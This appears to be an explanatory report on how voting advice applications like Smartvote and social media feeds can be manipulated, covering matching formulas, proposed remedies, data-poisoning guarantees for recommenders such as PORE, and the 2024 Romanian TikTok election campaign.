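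Counting changed results can also be misleading. In another test, Astante and colleagues added 1 to every penalty in the table. This raises each candidate's total over 20 questions by exactly 20, so the order of the totals cannot change. They still recorded a different top result for 22% of the simulated users, and regarded this as a serious robustness problem. The cause must be rounding. The tool rounds disagreement up to a whole percentage, and raising the maximum total from 720 to 740 shifts the points at which it rounds, which creates some ties for first place and breaks others. Much of the 23% to 27% that they found after changing a single penalty may also come from rounding. Measuring visibility, with tied candidates sharing places, is less sensitive to these rounding effects than counting changed results, because they tend to cancel out across voters.

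All the scores in the table come from Smartvote. Berdoz and colleagues found broadly the same results for the 2019 election, but that was also a Swiss election, with largely the same parties and another 75-question Smartvote questionnaire. Wahl-O-Mat also uses L1, but its calibration potential is unlikely to be 46%, because it offers no mild answers and a party could only switch to "neutral". Agreement count would probably also lose less accuracy in StemWijzer, which has only three answer options.

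The way answers are coded can change the matches even when the formula stays the same. Knudsen and colleagues used L1 in their audit of Altinget's tool and changed only the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree". A shorter distance favoured candidates with strong answers, and a longer one favoured moderates. The green party Alternativet gained up to 19.6% more top matches at the short end of the range, and the Social Democrats gained about 11% more at the long end. The L1 scores in the table therefore apply only to Smartvote's spacing, and a tool with different spacing would need its own scores.

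The best method for voters may also vary between countries. Mendez's *Modelling Proximity Versus Directional Logic in VAAs* examines whether the performance of proximity and directional algorithms depends on whether parties compete for the centre or move away from it. If it does, the small loss of accuracy from the angular and hybrid methods, which both give weight to direction, could be larger or smaller outside Switzerland.

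## What would make voting advice applications harder to manipulate?

Berdoz and colleagues proposed ten changes that could make a tool like Smartvote harder to manipulate. They had not tested any of them extensively and warned that some could do unintended harm. Politools was reviewing three of the ten when the paper appeared. The team published after the 2023 Swiss national election to give operators time to act before the next one in 2027. By late 2026, Smartvote had made two of the changes, including one of the three that had been under review.

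| Remedy | Attack it addresses | Under review | Smartvote in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 or angular distance instead of L2 | Answer calibration and optimization, choice of formula | Yes | Uses L1 |
| Yes-or-no answers for candidates | Answer calibration and optimization | No | Candidates still give graded answers |
| Deal-breakers instead of weights | Choice of weights | Yes | Keeps weights of 2, 1 and 0.5 |
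| Answering fewer questions | Question selection, correlated questions | Yes | Tells voters that more answers give a better match |
| Showing distance from the party average | Answer calibration and optimization | No | No change announced |
| Capping candidates per party | Diversification | No | No change announced |
| Random question order | Question order | No | No change announced |
| Seeded random tie-breaking | Ties broken by surname | No | No change announced |
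| Ranking lists by average position | List centralization | No | Adopted |
| Showing each voter's best match as 100% | Displayed percentages | No | Still shows a share of the largest distance |

### Changing the formula or the answer options

Changing the matching formula is the easiest remedy because voters and candidates don't have to do anything differently. smartvote gives no reason for its switch to L1, so it is unclear whether the ETH study prompted it. L1 greatly reduces the advantage of giving mild answers but doesn't remove it. The angular distance would remove it for the average party, but few voters could check an arccosine by hand. It is unknown how much a candidate who optimized their answers could gain under either formula.

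Calibration becomes impossible if candidates can answer only yes or no. Voters could keep all four options. This would also take away much of the operator's power to favour a party through the formula. If a voter's answer is *v*, a candidate who answers "no" is further away than one who answers "yes" by

L1: *v* − (100 − *v*) = 2*v* − 100

L2, squared: *v*² − (100 − *v*)² = 100 · (2*v* − 100)

The second difference is always 100 times the first. L1 and L2 therefore rank the candidates in the same order for any voter who weights all questions equally, and so do the angular and hybrid methods. A voter's "rather yes" counts half as much as a "yes" under all four methods.

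Yes-or-no questions would prevent candidates from expressing nuanced views. Someone who would raise the retirement age only with exceptions for manual workers would have to give the same answer as someone who wants no exceptions. Candidates could also still optimize their answers, because 75 such questions allow about 4 × 10²² combinations. But every false answer would be the opposite of the candidate's real position, which would make it easier for rivals and journalists to catch.

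An operator could instead keep the four options and move "rather yes" closer to "yes" on the scale. As that gap shrinks towards zero, only the side a candidate takes still matters. In Denmark, Knudsen and colleagues found that a smaller gap gave male candidates slightly more top matches, because it favours strong answers and men chose those more often (42.7% of the time, compared with 40.6% for women). The effect was at most about 2% for either group at any spacing they tried.

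### Deal-breakers and shorter questionnaires

Few voters know how the importance buttons affect the calculation. Under the deal-breaker proposal, a voter could skip a question, answer it normally or mark it as a deal-breaker, which would exclude every candidate who answered differently. To avoid an empty ranking, the tool could sort candidates first by how many deal-breakers they fail and then by distance from the voter. A milder version would exclude only candidates who took the opposite side on the question.

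The strict version penalizes calibration, because a candidate who softens "yes" to "rather yes" is removed from the results of every voter who answered "yes" and marked the question. It also removes candidates whose moderate answers are honest. The milder version keeps both kinds of candidate.

Either version makes a single answer matter far more. Under L1, a candidate who adopts the voter's answer to an important question reduces the distance by at most 200, but with deal-breakers the same change could move the candidate from exclusion to first place. This increases the incentive to lie about one popular issue and to write a question about it. Extreme changes to the weights shifted party visibility by only about 15%, so deal-breakers could easily create a bigger problem than they solve.

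Letting voters skip questions is meant to limit the influence of a question writer who has stacked the questionnaire. If there are five similar questions about immigration, a voter who cares little about the subject can skip most of them. Voters who answer everything get no protection. The main objection is that short questionnaires give less reliable results. Bachmann, Sarasua and Bernstein (2024), in *Fast and Adaptive Questionnaires for Voting Advice Applications*, found that the accuracy of condensed questionnaires such as Smartvote's stayed below 40%. But if accuracy means agreement with the full questionnaire, this finding is a poor argument against skipping questions when the full questionnaire has been manipulated.

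Neither remedy limits who writes the questions. According to smartvote's *Questionnaire*, users sent in 1,200 of the proposals for the 2019 election, but parties, interest groups and project partners had no part in the selection. Excluding these groups stops them from choosing the questions but does not restrict the smartvote team's choices.

Rescaling the percentages so that every voter's best candidate shows 100% would stop supporters of some parties from seeing systematically lower numbers. It would also hide when even a voter's best candidate is a poor match.

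### Exposing unusual candidates and limiting large parties

Voters could judge a candidate's honesty better if the tool showed how far the candidate's answers are from the party's average. This helps detect a candidate who adjusts answers strategically, unless the rest of the party does the same. Suppose "yes" counts as 100 and "rather yes" as 75, and all ten candidates of a party sincerely answer "yes" to a question. If one of them switches to "rather yes", the average falls to 97.5 and that candidate is 22.5 points away from it. If all ten switch, the average falls to 75 and nobody stands out. The display would also cast suspicion on candidates who sincerely disagree with their party.

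Smartvote's smartmap already does something similar. It places candidates with similar answers close together, so a candidate far from the rest of the party is easy to spot. However, the map reduces a whole questionnaire to two coordinates, so a few false answers would barely change a candidate's position.

A cap on the number of candidates recommended from each party would address diversification. Each party's share of the places would depend on how close the voter is to the party's average position. If a voter is equally close to two parties, each gets half the places, even if one fields 30 candidates and the other 10. However, a voter whose closest candidates all belong to one party would no longer see all of them. The operator would also need a rule for what counts as a party, because otherwise a party could recover its lost places through its youth wing. Swiss youth wings have their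 own names, and Berdoz and colleagues merged seven of them with their parent parties before analysing the data.

Ranking lists by their candidates' average answers can make divided lists look moderate. It also removes a restraint on parties with only one list, which can now vary their candidates' answers without making the list less visible.

### Random order and random ties

Randomizing the question order for each voter has little downside. Voters would still skip more questions towards the end, but different people would skip different questions, so no party would benefit systematically. The match would remain reproducible because the distance between a voter and a party doesn't depend on the order of the questions. The drawback is that voters would jump from one topic to another.

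The proposal for ties is to order the tied candidates using a seed, a number derived from the voter's ID. A program uses the seed to generate a sequence that looks random but is always the same for that seed. One voter might see Ammann before Zimmermann and another the reverse, but each would see the same order on returning. The operator assigns the IDs and writes the program, so outsiders would have to be able to check both.

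Voters depend on such checks for most of what an operator does. Ladner, in *Politikwissenschaftliche Aspekte von Online-Wahlhilfen*, calls for as much transparency as possible about who provides voting advice applications and how they work.

### Why some answers will always do better

No remedy can remove the reward for choosing popular answers. For any given formula, voters and rival candidates, each possible set of answers gives a candidate a specific level of visibility, and because the number of sets is finite, at least one gives the most. Choosing the formula at random after the candidates have answered would not help, because at least one set would still give the highest average visibility.

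Making every set of candidates equally visible would defeat the tool's purpose. If 60% of voters want a higher retirement age and 40% don't, a tool that shows people the candidates they agree with has to show candidates who support the increase to more voters than candidates who oppose it. Visibility could be equal only if voters' opinions were unusually evenly spread or the tool ignored their answers.

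The best answers are not always the obvious ones. In this example of Anscombe's paradox, five voters answer three questions. Candidate A answers "yes" to all three and candidate B answers "no" to all three.

| Voter | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Disagreements with A | Disagreements with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
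| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 |

On each question, three of the five voters say "yes", so A always takes the majority's side. But B is closer to three of the five voters, and so ranks first for them, under L1, L2 and agreement count. A candidate who copies opinion polls question by question may therefore do badly.

A defence can still limit how much a candidate gains from a small misreport, but only down to a certain level. In Zurich, the average candidate appeared in the top 36 for about 3.5% of voters, and the optimized artificial candidate for 53.4%. Changing at most 75 answers, one at a time, turns the first candidate's answers into the second's. The total gain is about 50 percentage points, so at least one of those changes must gain about 0.67 points or more. No formula can lower that figure without also reducing the gap between the most visible position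 and the average one. A good formula can, however, prevent a handful of changes from producing most of the gain. L2 failed to do this when a party merely softened its answers.

The other kind of defence deters misreporting or makes it difficult. Smartvote's deadline for candidates makes it harder for them to adapt their answers to their rivals', but it does little to stop a party with a good opinion poll from misreporting.

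### Checking answers against parliamentary votes

A false answer is riskier if someone is likely to expose it. Politools is well placed to expose false answers because it runs both Smartvote and smartmonitor, a platform for analysing parliament. According to Politools' *Tätigkeits- und Rechenschaftsbericht 2025* (2026), smartmonitor was in regular operation in 2025, with only minor improvements planned. The report's list of press coverage includes a February 2025 *Solothurner Zeitung* article whose headline translates roughly as "Promised this, voted like this".

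In the study by Etter and colleagues, the median Swiss member of parliament departed from the predicted vote just 0.3% of the time, but that figure covers only the most predictable votes. Comparing members' answers directly with their votes on the same issue avoids this problem but leaves little data. With the 34 questions that Schwarz and colleagues could use, a single departure would lower a member's score by about three percentage points.

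Most candidates never face this test, because the National Council has only 200 seats and 4,983 candidates answered the 2023 questionnaire, so at most 4% of them could go on to vote there. The evidence also arrives after the election, so it can deter a member who wants a second term but not a newcomer who mainly wants to win a seat. Even a clear departure from a candidate's answers can have an innocent explanation, such as a compromise in the final text of a bill.

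The check cannot detect calibration, because members vote only yes or no, so it would work better combined with the yes-or-no remedy. If candidates could answer only yes or no, one who wanted more visibility would have to change sides, and a later vote could reveal the switch.

### Questionnaires that adapt to the voter

An adaptive questionnaire chooses each question on the basis of the voter's earlier answers. Its purpose is to give better advice to people who stop early, though it also changes what an adversary can exploit. von Däniken, in *A Faster Path to Tailor-Made Voting Advice*, describes a version that researchers at the University of Zurich developed with Smartvote. It works in four steps:

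1. The program uses the candidates' answers to place them on a map with two axes, roughly left–right and liberal–conservative.
2. For each question, it estimates how likely a person at any point on the map is to answer "yes".
3. It places the voter on the map using the answers so far.
4. It asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict for someone at that point, then updates the voter's position and repeats.

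A voter who rejects Switzerland's bilateral agreements with the EU will almost certainly reject EU membership too, so asking about membership would give the program little new information. A yes-or-no question yields one bit of information when the chance of a "yes" is 50%, but only 0.47 bits when it is 90%.

After half the questions, 70% of the recommended candidates were the same as with the full questionnaire, or about 25 of 36 for a Zurich voter. Sigfrid (2024) developed another adaptive test in *IRT for voting advice applications*. It uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that link a person's answers to an underlying position.

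Smartvote plans to introduce adaptive questions but has set no date. von Däniken reports that the team still had to solve some technical problems and that its servers have limited capacity. Politools also has limited resources, with no more than ten full-time positions and a loss of 133,371 Swiss francs in 2025. The map is already in place. It uses IXPLORE, an algorithm developed by Fynn Bachmann of the Zurich team and described in a smartvote method description dated September 2026. IXPLORE alternates between estimating the "yes" probabilities for each question and moving each candidate to the position that best fits their answers, until the positions settle. For now, it affects only the map, not the recommendations.

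Adaptive questions would create several openings for manipulation that nobody appears to have measured. In a fixed questionnaire scored by L1 distance, a candidate's answers affect only that candidate's distance from a voter. In an adaptive questionnaire, candidates' answers also shape the map and therefore affect which questions voters see. A party with hundreds of candidates could coordinate their answers to make a favourable question harder to predict, and the program would then ask it more often.

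IXPLORE can also build the map from the candidates who answer first and add later ones without recalculating the question models. This stops later candidates from distorting the map but gives early ones all the influence over it. An operator could reduce the risk that early candidates distort it by waiting until the deadline to build the map, or by giving each party equal influence regardless of how many candidates it has.

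Adaptive questioning also focuses on fewer questions. Every voter starts with no answers, so everyone gets the same first question unless the program adds some randomness. A candidate who can work out which questions come early has fewer answers to falsify. Random order is the remedy for manipulated question order, but it conflicts with choosing the most informative question. A program could compromise by choosing at random among the few most informative questions.

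Fake voters are no threat as long as the program learns only from candidates. They could become one in a tool that has no candidate answers to start from. For such cases, the Zurich researchers had ChatGPT answer the Smartvote questionnaire as a supporter of a given party, and its answers clustered by party on the map much as real answers do. If a tool started from such generated answers, whoever picked the language model and wrote its instructions would influence which questions the first real users see.

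### What the mathematics of collective decisions has settled

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, which Flanigan and Volić include in their survey. Arrow proved that no method for combining rankings of three or more alternatives can meet three conditions at once. The conditions are that no single voter dictates the result, that the result respects unanimous preferences, and that the order of any two alternatives depends only on how voters rank those two.

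A voting advice application doesn't combine its users' preferences, but Arrow's impossibility theorem can be applied to it by treating each question as a voter that ranks the candidates by how close they are to the user's answer. The matching method then combines 75 rankings into one. L1 avoids the impossibility because it uses the size of each gap as well as the order. But somebody has to decide how large the gap between "yes" and "rather yes" is, and the Danish audit showed how much depends on that decision.

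The median voter theorem is more directly relevant to manipulation. If all voters lie on a single line and prefer the nearer candidate, the median voter's favourite position beats any other in a head-to-head contest. In a tool with one question and two candidates, a candidate's best answer is therefore exactly that position. The result does not hold in general with more questions, as the five-voter example shows, and with more candidates the best answer also depends on the rivals' positions.

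The main questions about voting advice applications are still open. Researchers don't know which desirable properties a matching method can combine, how small the gain from misreporting can be in a tool that still gives useful advice, or where candidates would end up if all of them responded to the formula and to each other. Smoothed analysis, which Flanigan and Volić describe for voting rules, might help. Researchers start from the worst possible set of preferences, add a little random noise and check whether the problem survives. They have already applied this technique to Arrow's theorem. Applied to matching methods, it could separate weaknesses that need an improbable arrangement of voters from those that a party could expect to exploit in a real election.

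## What guarantees exist against fake accounts?

Fake voters cannot change a real voter's ranking on Smartvote, but a social media feed learns from all its users, so anyone who controls enough accounts can corrupt its training data. Researchers call this data poisoning and have proved several guarantees against it, mostly for recommenders of films and products. Most of these guarantees protect the average recommendation, whereas a campaign wants to promote one candidate.

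### How fake profiles work

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with four users who have rated some of five items. The recommender suggests item 5 to the first user and item 1 to the third. A fake fifth user then gives high ratings to items 2, 3 and 4. After retraining, the first user gets item 4 and the third gets item 2, although neither has done anything differently.

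A fake profile usually combines the target item with filler items that make it look like a real person's. In an average attack, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, each fake gives the target the top rating and each filler item a random rating close to its usual score. In a segment attack, the fakes also give high ratings to items that a particular group likes, so the recommender treats the fakes as similar to that group. To reach gardeners on a feed, for example, a campaign could have its accounts watch gardening videos for a few weeks and then like a candidate's clip. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) uses the term "group attacks" for attempts to reach one group of users rather than all users.

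People have long paid for this kind of influence. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) mentions a side market in favourable ratings on the news site Digg. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 Guardian report that Facebook employees had found more than 30 cases of political manipulation involving 25 countries.

It is less clear how many fake accounts a successful attack needs. *Spattack* (2025) points out that many published attacks assume access to all or much of the platform's interaction data, which outsiders rarely have. *IndirectAD* (2025) needs fewer fake profiles than direct promotion because it links the target to a second item, through which it reaches the intended users. But the tests used public datasets, without the bot detection a real platform would use.

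Detection software looks for profiles whose ratings stray unusually far from the average or that suspiciously resemble other profiles. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method, LoRec, which asks a language model how likely each user is to be fraudulent and gives suspicious users less weight in training. But attackers can adapt to any known test, and a stricter test also flags more genuine users. A mathematical guarantee would hold no matter how the attacker wrote the profiles.

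### Three measures of damage

Prediction shift is the average change in an item's predicted rating:

prediction shift = Σ (prediction after the attack − prediction before) / number of users

Prediction shift suits systems that predict star ratings. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) used it to test attacks that lower a film's predicted ratings. One robust method kept the average shift close to zero, while the shift under competing methods was large enough that far fewer users might see the film. Prediction shift alone does not measure how many users would stop seeing it, because that depends on how close the film was to the cut-off for being recommended.

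The hit ratio of a promoted item is the share of users whose top *N* recommendations include it. For a candidate, this is the same as *k*-visibility, so it is the measure that matters most to a campaign.

The third measure is the overlap between each user's top-*N* list before and after the attack. Jaccard similarity calculates this by dividing the number of items the two lists share by the number of distinct items across both. This can reveal changes that an accuracy score misses. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two users each get three recommendations. After an attack, one user has gained a suitable item and the other has lost one, so overall accuracy is the same, but each user's new list has a Jaccard similarity of only 0.5 with the original.

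Overlap, like average quality, barely changes when an attack has a single target. If the same candidate displaces one item in everybody's top ten, the Jaccard similarity between the old and new lists is still 9/11, or 0.82.

### A limit on average distortion

Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved a limit that holds for every possible set of fake ratings. Let *q* be the share of profiles that manipulators supply, and *n* the number of items that a genuine user has rated. Then

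average distortion ≤ (1/*n*) · ln(1 / (1 − *q*))

Distortion here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The limit applies to linear algorithms. When such an algorithm learns from two sets of profiles together, its probabilities are the average of those it would learn from each set alone, weighted by the size of each set.

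The limit holds because mixing in fake data can lower the probability of any sequence of honest ratings, but never to less than 1 − *q* times its original value. This caps the total distortion at ln(1 / (1 − *q*)), however long the sequence is, so the maximum average distortion per prediction shrinks as the sequence grows. As a user rates more items, it becomes clearer that the honest profiles describe that user better than the fake ones do, and the fakes lose influence.

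On a rating scale from 0 to 1, the typical (root-mean-square) error that manipulators cause is at most √( ln(1 / (1 − *q*)) / 2*n* ), where *q* is the fraction of profiles that are fake and *n* is the number of ratings. Three ratings are enough to keep this error below 0.05 if 1% of the profiles are fake, 22 if 10% are fake, and 139 if half are fake.

Nearest-neighbour algorithms, which base predictions on the most similar users, have no such protection. Yan and Van Roy construct a case in which manipulators copy every honest profile and add wrong ratings for the items left unrated. The copies match a user as well as the honest profiles do, so the typical error stays at about 0.24 however many items the user rates.

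They also tested three algorithms on 200,000 Netflix ratings of 500 films, adding fake profiles that promoted half the films and made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. The nearest-neighbour algorithm far exceeded the theoretical limit. A linear algorithm stayed below it, as did one that becomes approximately linear with enough data.

Yan and Van Roy state that their result does not protect any individual item. With 10% fakes, the squared errors over all predictions can total as much as 0.053. The limit allows this whole amount to fall on a single prediction, which would then be off by 0.23. An attacker promoting one candidate would want to concentrate the error on that candidate.

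### Making raters earn their influence

The influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007, gives new accounts almost no influence and lets them earn more. It works separately for each user who receives recommendations. When another account rates an item, the system records how much the rating changed its prediction for that user. If the user later rates the same item, the account gains influence if its rating made the prediction more accurate and loses influence if it made the prediction less accurate.

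The system limits the damage an account can do on the next item to its past net contribution plus a small starting allowance of *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of fake accounts it must withstand and *c* is the total damage allowed. With *c* = 1 and *n* = 1,000, every account starts with an allowance of 0.001. This makes the system (*n*, *c*)-robust, meaning that *n* fake accounts cannot cause more than *c* of immediate damage, summed over all items.

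Genuine newcomers also start with almost no influence, so the system wastes some of their information. The loss per honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(*n*/*c*), so with *c* = 1, preparing for a million fakes instead of a thousand only doubles this limit. Resnick and Sami also proved that any (*n*, *c*)-robust system must lose information at this rate in the worst case, because a few ratings are not enough to distinguish an informed person from a random guesser. No useful recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fakes, since it would have to ignore everybody to do so.

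This guarantee is weak protection for a campaign because it limits only the damage summed over all items. An account can spend months rating football clips accurately, then use all its accumulated credit on one political video the day before an election. Its net damage stays below *c*, but the damage on that video may be much greater. The guarantee also doesn't cover indirect effects, such as a rating that distorts later predictions.

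*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) gives a related guarantee for people who must decide whom to deal with. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if their preferences are incompatible, which would suit a politically divided population. However, it limits the harm from dealing with bad users, not how widely an item is shown.

### PORE: a vote among many recommenders

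PORE protects the recommendation list itself. Jia and colleagues call a recommender (*e*, *r*)-provably robust for a user if at least *r* of that user's top *N* items survive any attack with at most *e* fake accounts. The attacker may know all the data and the algorithm, and each fake may rate as many items as it likes. PORE can wrap around any existing algorithm, and works in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users, for example 200 out of 943.
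2. Train a separate recommender on the ratings of those users alone.
3. Let it recommend one item to each user in the sample.
4. Repeat this many times, 100,000 by default, and count how often each item was recommended to each user.
5. Show each user the *N* items with the most votes.

Small random samples of accounts often contain no fakes. If a platform has 100,000 real and 1,000 fake accounts, a random sample of 50 contains no fakes about 61% of the time, since (100/101)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. A sample of 200 contains none only about 14% of the time.

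To calculate *r*, PORE makes the worst-case assumption that one fake account in a sample gives the attacker control of the votes from that sample's recommender. An item is safe if it has so many votes from clean samples that the attacker cannot lift enough other items above it. PORE counts votes from only a random selection of all possible samples, so it uses cautious statistical estimates of the full counts. With the default settings, the chance that the certificate is wrong for even one user is at most 0.1%.

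Small samples are safer, but they give each recommender less to learn from. They also cause a problem on large platforms, because a user gets votes only from recommenders whose samples include that user. With samples of 200 out of 943 people, a given user is in about 21% of the samples, so 100,000 recommenders yield about 21,000 votes for that user. With samples of 50 out of 100,000 people, the same number of recommenders yields about 50. Getting back to 21,000 would take roughly 42 million recommenders.

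### How much PORE can certify

Jia and colleagues tested PORE on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They hid some of each user's ratings and counted how many of the ten recommended films were among the hidden ones. Without an attack, PORE barely reduced accuracy. On the dataset with 943 users, one standard algorithm scored 33.1% alone and 33.3% inside PORE. On a dataset with 6,040 users, the same algorithm's score fell from 27.0% to 26.3%, while another's rose from 32.4% to 36.3%. These tests used larger samples than the main tests of the guarantee, but the team reports that sample size has little effect on accuracy without an attack.

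The guarantees are much weaker than these scores. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared PORE with its own method on the 943-user dataset. The table shows certified precision, the share of ten recommendations guaranteed to be among a user's hidden films whatever the fake accounts do.

| Fake accounts added | PORE | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 20.9% |
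| 3 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 1.8% |

Three fake accounts, about 0.3% of the total, reduce PORE's guarantee from two suitable films in ten to about half a film. With the default settings, PORE's formula cannot certify any recommendation for any user once there are 11 fake accounts. Real attacks may do much less damage than the worst case, so 11 fake accounts would not necessarily ruin the recommendations.

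Lai and colleagues improved on PORE by assuming that each fake rates at most ten films, since an account that rated hundreds would be easy to spot. Their method randomly deletes whole accounts and individual ratings before training. If it deletes an account with probability *a* and a rating with probability *b*, the chance that nothing remains of *e* fakes with ten ratings each is

( *a* + (1 − *a*) · *b*¹⁰ )ᵉ

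With *a* = 0.9, this is at least 35% for ten fake accounts but practically zero for 1,000 unless *b* is very close to 1. The advantage over PORE shrinks from 45% with three fakes to 20% with ten.

A more recent result limits how much one item can gain, which is more relevant to elections, but it covers a different attack. In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied new, unwatched videos, which platforms rank by their content. Adding captions, stickers and hashtags raised a video's rank by 32 percentile points among users to whom it was unrelated. The share of those users who had it in their top 500 rose from 1.5% to 15.2%.

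The defence proposed by Wang and colleagues ranks a new video mainly by its frames and guarantees that no edit to the cover or title can change its score by more than a fixed amount. It cut the gain from such edits by 81%. But they assume that the creator controls no other accounts. Once a video has viewers, the platform ranks it with a model that learns from their behaviour, so fake accounts can influence its ranking.

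### Why one unprotected place is enough

Even if PORE could guarantee nine of ten recommendations for every user, far more than it achieved on film ratings, a campaign could still take the tenth place in every list. Its candidate's hit ratio would then rise from 0 to 100%, a *d* of 100 percentage points in the (*b*, *d*) notation. Jia and colleagues designed PORE to withstand attacks on overall recommendation quality and leave targeted promotion to future work. They write that a guarantee against targeted promotion would put an upper limit on how many genuine users see the promoted item.

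The voting step makes such a limit hard to prove. In the example with 1,000 fakes and samples of 50, about 39% of the samples that include a given user also include a fake. If each recommender votes for one item, the tenth most popular item can have at most a tenth of the clean votes, or about 6% of the total. An attacker who controls 39% of the votes can push a candidate above that item.

The platform could rule this out only if fewer than one in eleven of these samples contained a fake account. With samples of 50, that means fewer than about 195 fakes among 100,000 real accounts. Samples of ten would raise the limit to about 1,060, but a recommender trained on ten people is unlikely to make good recommendations.

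PORE's other assumptions also fit elections badly. It needs a value for *e*, but a platform doesn't know how many of its accounts are fake. Estimates may arrive only after people have voted, as in the Romanian TikTok case of 2024. The calculation of *r* also starts from data without any fakes, and a platform can hardly be sure it has such data in the middle of a campaign.

Film ratings are also an easier setting than a feed that carries political videos. MovieLens users rated 106 films each on average in the smaller dataset, and their taste in films probably changes slowly. A feed has to rank a candidate's new video within hours, based on a few seconds of viewing by people who may never have watched anything political.

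PORE's guarantee covers only a single round of training, and its most serious omission may be feedback over time. Fake accounts get a video shown to real people, some of whom watch and share it, and the feed then learns from their behaviour. These real people don't count towards *e*, even though they would not have seen the video without the fake accounts. *CoSimRec* (2026) simulates this loop and measures whether coordinated promotion increases exposure and engagement among non-bot accounts.

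### Requiring agreement across groups

Another approach is to change how votes count. Community Notes, the scheme through which users of X add context to posts, favours notes that people with different views rate as helpful. Its algorithm learns from past ratings where each rater and each note stands, using a formula of this kind:

rating ≈ constant + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + rater's position · note's position

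The last term accounts for one-sided support. If 1,000 accounts on one side all praise a note that suits their views, the formula attributes most of the praise to those views, and the note's helpfulness score barely rises.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a feed scores each video by its approval rate in camp A or camp B, whichever is lower. Each camp has 1,000 raters, and a video has 90% approval in A and 10% in B, so its score is 10%. Adding 1,000 fake supporters to A doesn't change the score. But if those accounts first spend a few weeks voting like members of B, the system will place them in B. Their support then raises approval there to 1,100 out of 2,000, and the video's score to 55%. The rule therefore makes attackers prepare, but it doesn't limit how much they gain afterwards.

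The same accounts could also use the rule to veto videos. If a video has 70% approval in both camps, 1,000 fake opponents in B reduce its score to 35% without persuading anyone in A.

Cross-group agreement is also a questionable goal for ranking candidates, because opposition from half the country does not make a candidate worse. A feed that ranked political videos by cross-group agreement would favour centrists, much as the L2 distance does in a voting advice application. The goal makes sense for a factual note, which both sides ought to be able to accept.

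### Robust medians

Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which should be recommended, combines their judgements with a robust form of the median. *Solidago* (2022) describes Tournesol's scoring pipeline. An ordinary median is harder to manipulate than an average because an extreme score counts no more than a mild one on the same side of the median. If most raters give a video similar scores, a few fake accounts can barely change its median.

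Political videos often divide people, however, and then a few fake scores can make the median jump. Suppose 51 people score a video at −1 and 49 score it at +1, so the median is −1. Three fake scores of +1 would put the majority at +1 and move the median there.

Adding a pull towards a neutral score of 0 prevents the jump. Write *x* for each rater's score, and choose the final score *z* that minimizes

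*z*² / (2*L*) + Σ |*z* − *x*|

One extra account can then move the result by at most *L*, whatever score it gives. With *L* = 0.01, the divided video starts at −0.02, and the three fakes raise it only to +0.01. Unlike PORE, this rule limits the effect of any given number of fakes on a single item, though it limits only the item's score, not its place in the ranking.

An attacker with enough accounts can still defeat this protection. In this example, 102 fakes would push the video to the maximum score of +1. The platform could reduce *L* to 0.001, so that the attacker would need about 1,000 fakes, but then 100 genuine raters who all loved a video could raise it only to 0.1. This would hurt new candidates with few supporters most. A platform can ease this trade-off by giving verified people more weight than unverified accounts. The guarantee then depends on how hard it is to fake the verification.

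## How can a platform's election feed be tested, and what does the law require?

No published guarantee limits how far fake accounts can promote one candidate in a social media feed, so regulators and researchers have to rely on tests. Much of the European debate stems from Romania's presidential election of November 2024, which a court annulled partly because of a campaign on TikTok.

### The Romanian election of 2024

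Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, entered the race in October and declared no campaign spending. Four weeks before the vote, polls gave him less than 1%, according to *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online. He was at 10.6% on 20 and 21 November, and on 24 November he came first with almost 23%, or more than 2 million votes. His TikTok followers and video views tripled in the last two weeks before the vote.

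Romanian intelligence counted almost 25,000 pro-Georgescu TikTok accounts that became very active in those same two weeks. Of these, 797 had existed since 2016. Each account connected from its own IP address, so nobody could link them technically to a single network.

The campaign worked largely through comments. Organisers on Telegram and Discord handed out finished videos and told supporters to re-edit them with TikTok's own tools so that the platform would treat them as original. They also asked supporters to praise Georgescu under popular posts, including rival candidates' posts. According to VIGINUM, masses of comments linking his name to certain keywords made him look like an emerging trend, and TikTok then recommended videos about him to people who had been watching other things.

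More than 100 influencers, with a combined following of about 8 million, also took part without knowing it. They were paid to describe an ideal president without naming anyone, and coordinated accounts then filled their comment sections with Georgescu's name. According to *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025), a PR agency had commissioned the posts for a rival party, the National Liberals, and someone changed the agreed hashtags. The marketing platform that hired the influencers denies promoting any candidate.

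TikTok's findings changed within weeks. In November, TikTok (2024) reported no evidence of a covert influence operation in the presidential race. In running updates on its election measures, TikTok (2024) then disclosed a network of 78 accounts that promoted Georgescu and, on 17 December, another of 4,453 accounts run from Turkey. In January, it announced that it had banned 22,764 more accounts from the Turkish network by the end of December, bringing the total to 27,217. The accounts in the Turkish network posted comments rather than videos and had about three followers each. TikTok does not know who paid the seller of fake engagement that ran them. The accounts mainly promoted AUR, a nationalist party with its own presidential candidate, and to a smaller extent Georgescu.

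| Who counted | Accounts | What the accounts did, according to the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian intelligence | almost 25,000 | Promoted Georgescu in the last two weeks |
| Romanian prosecutors | more than 20,000 | Posted over 2.1 million comments supporting Georgescu |
| TikTok, 6 December 2024 | 78 | Promoted Georgescu |
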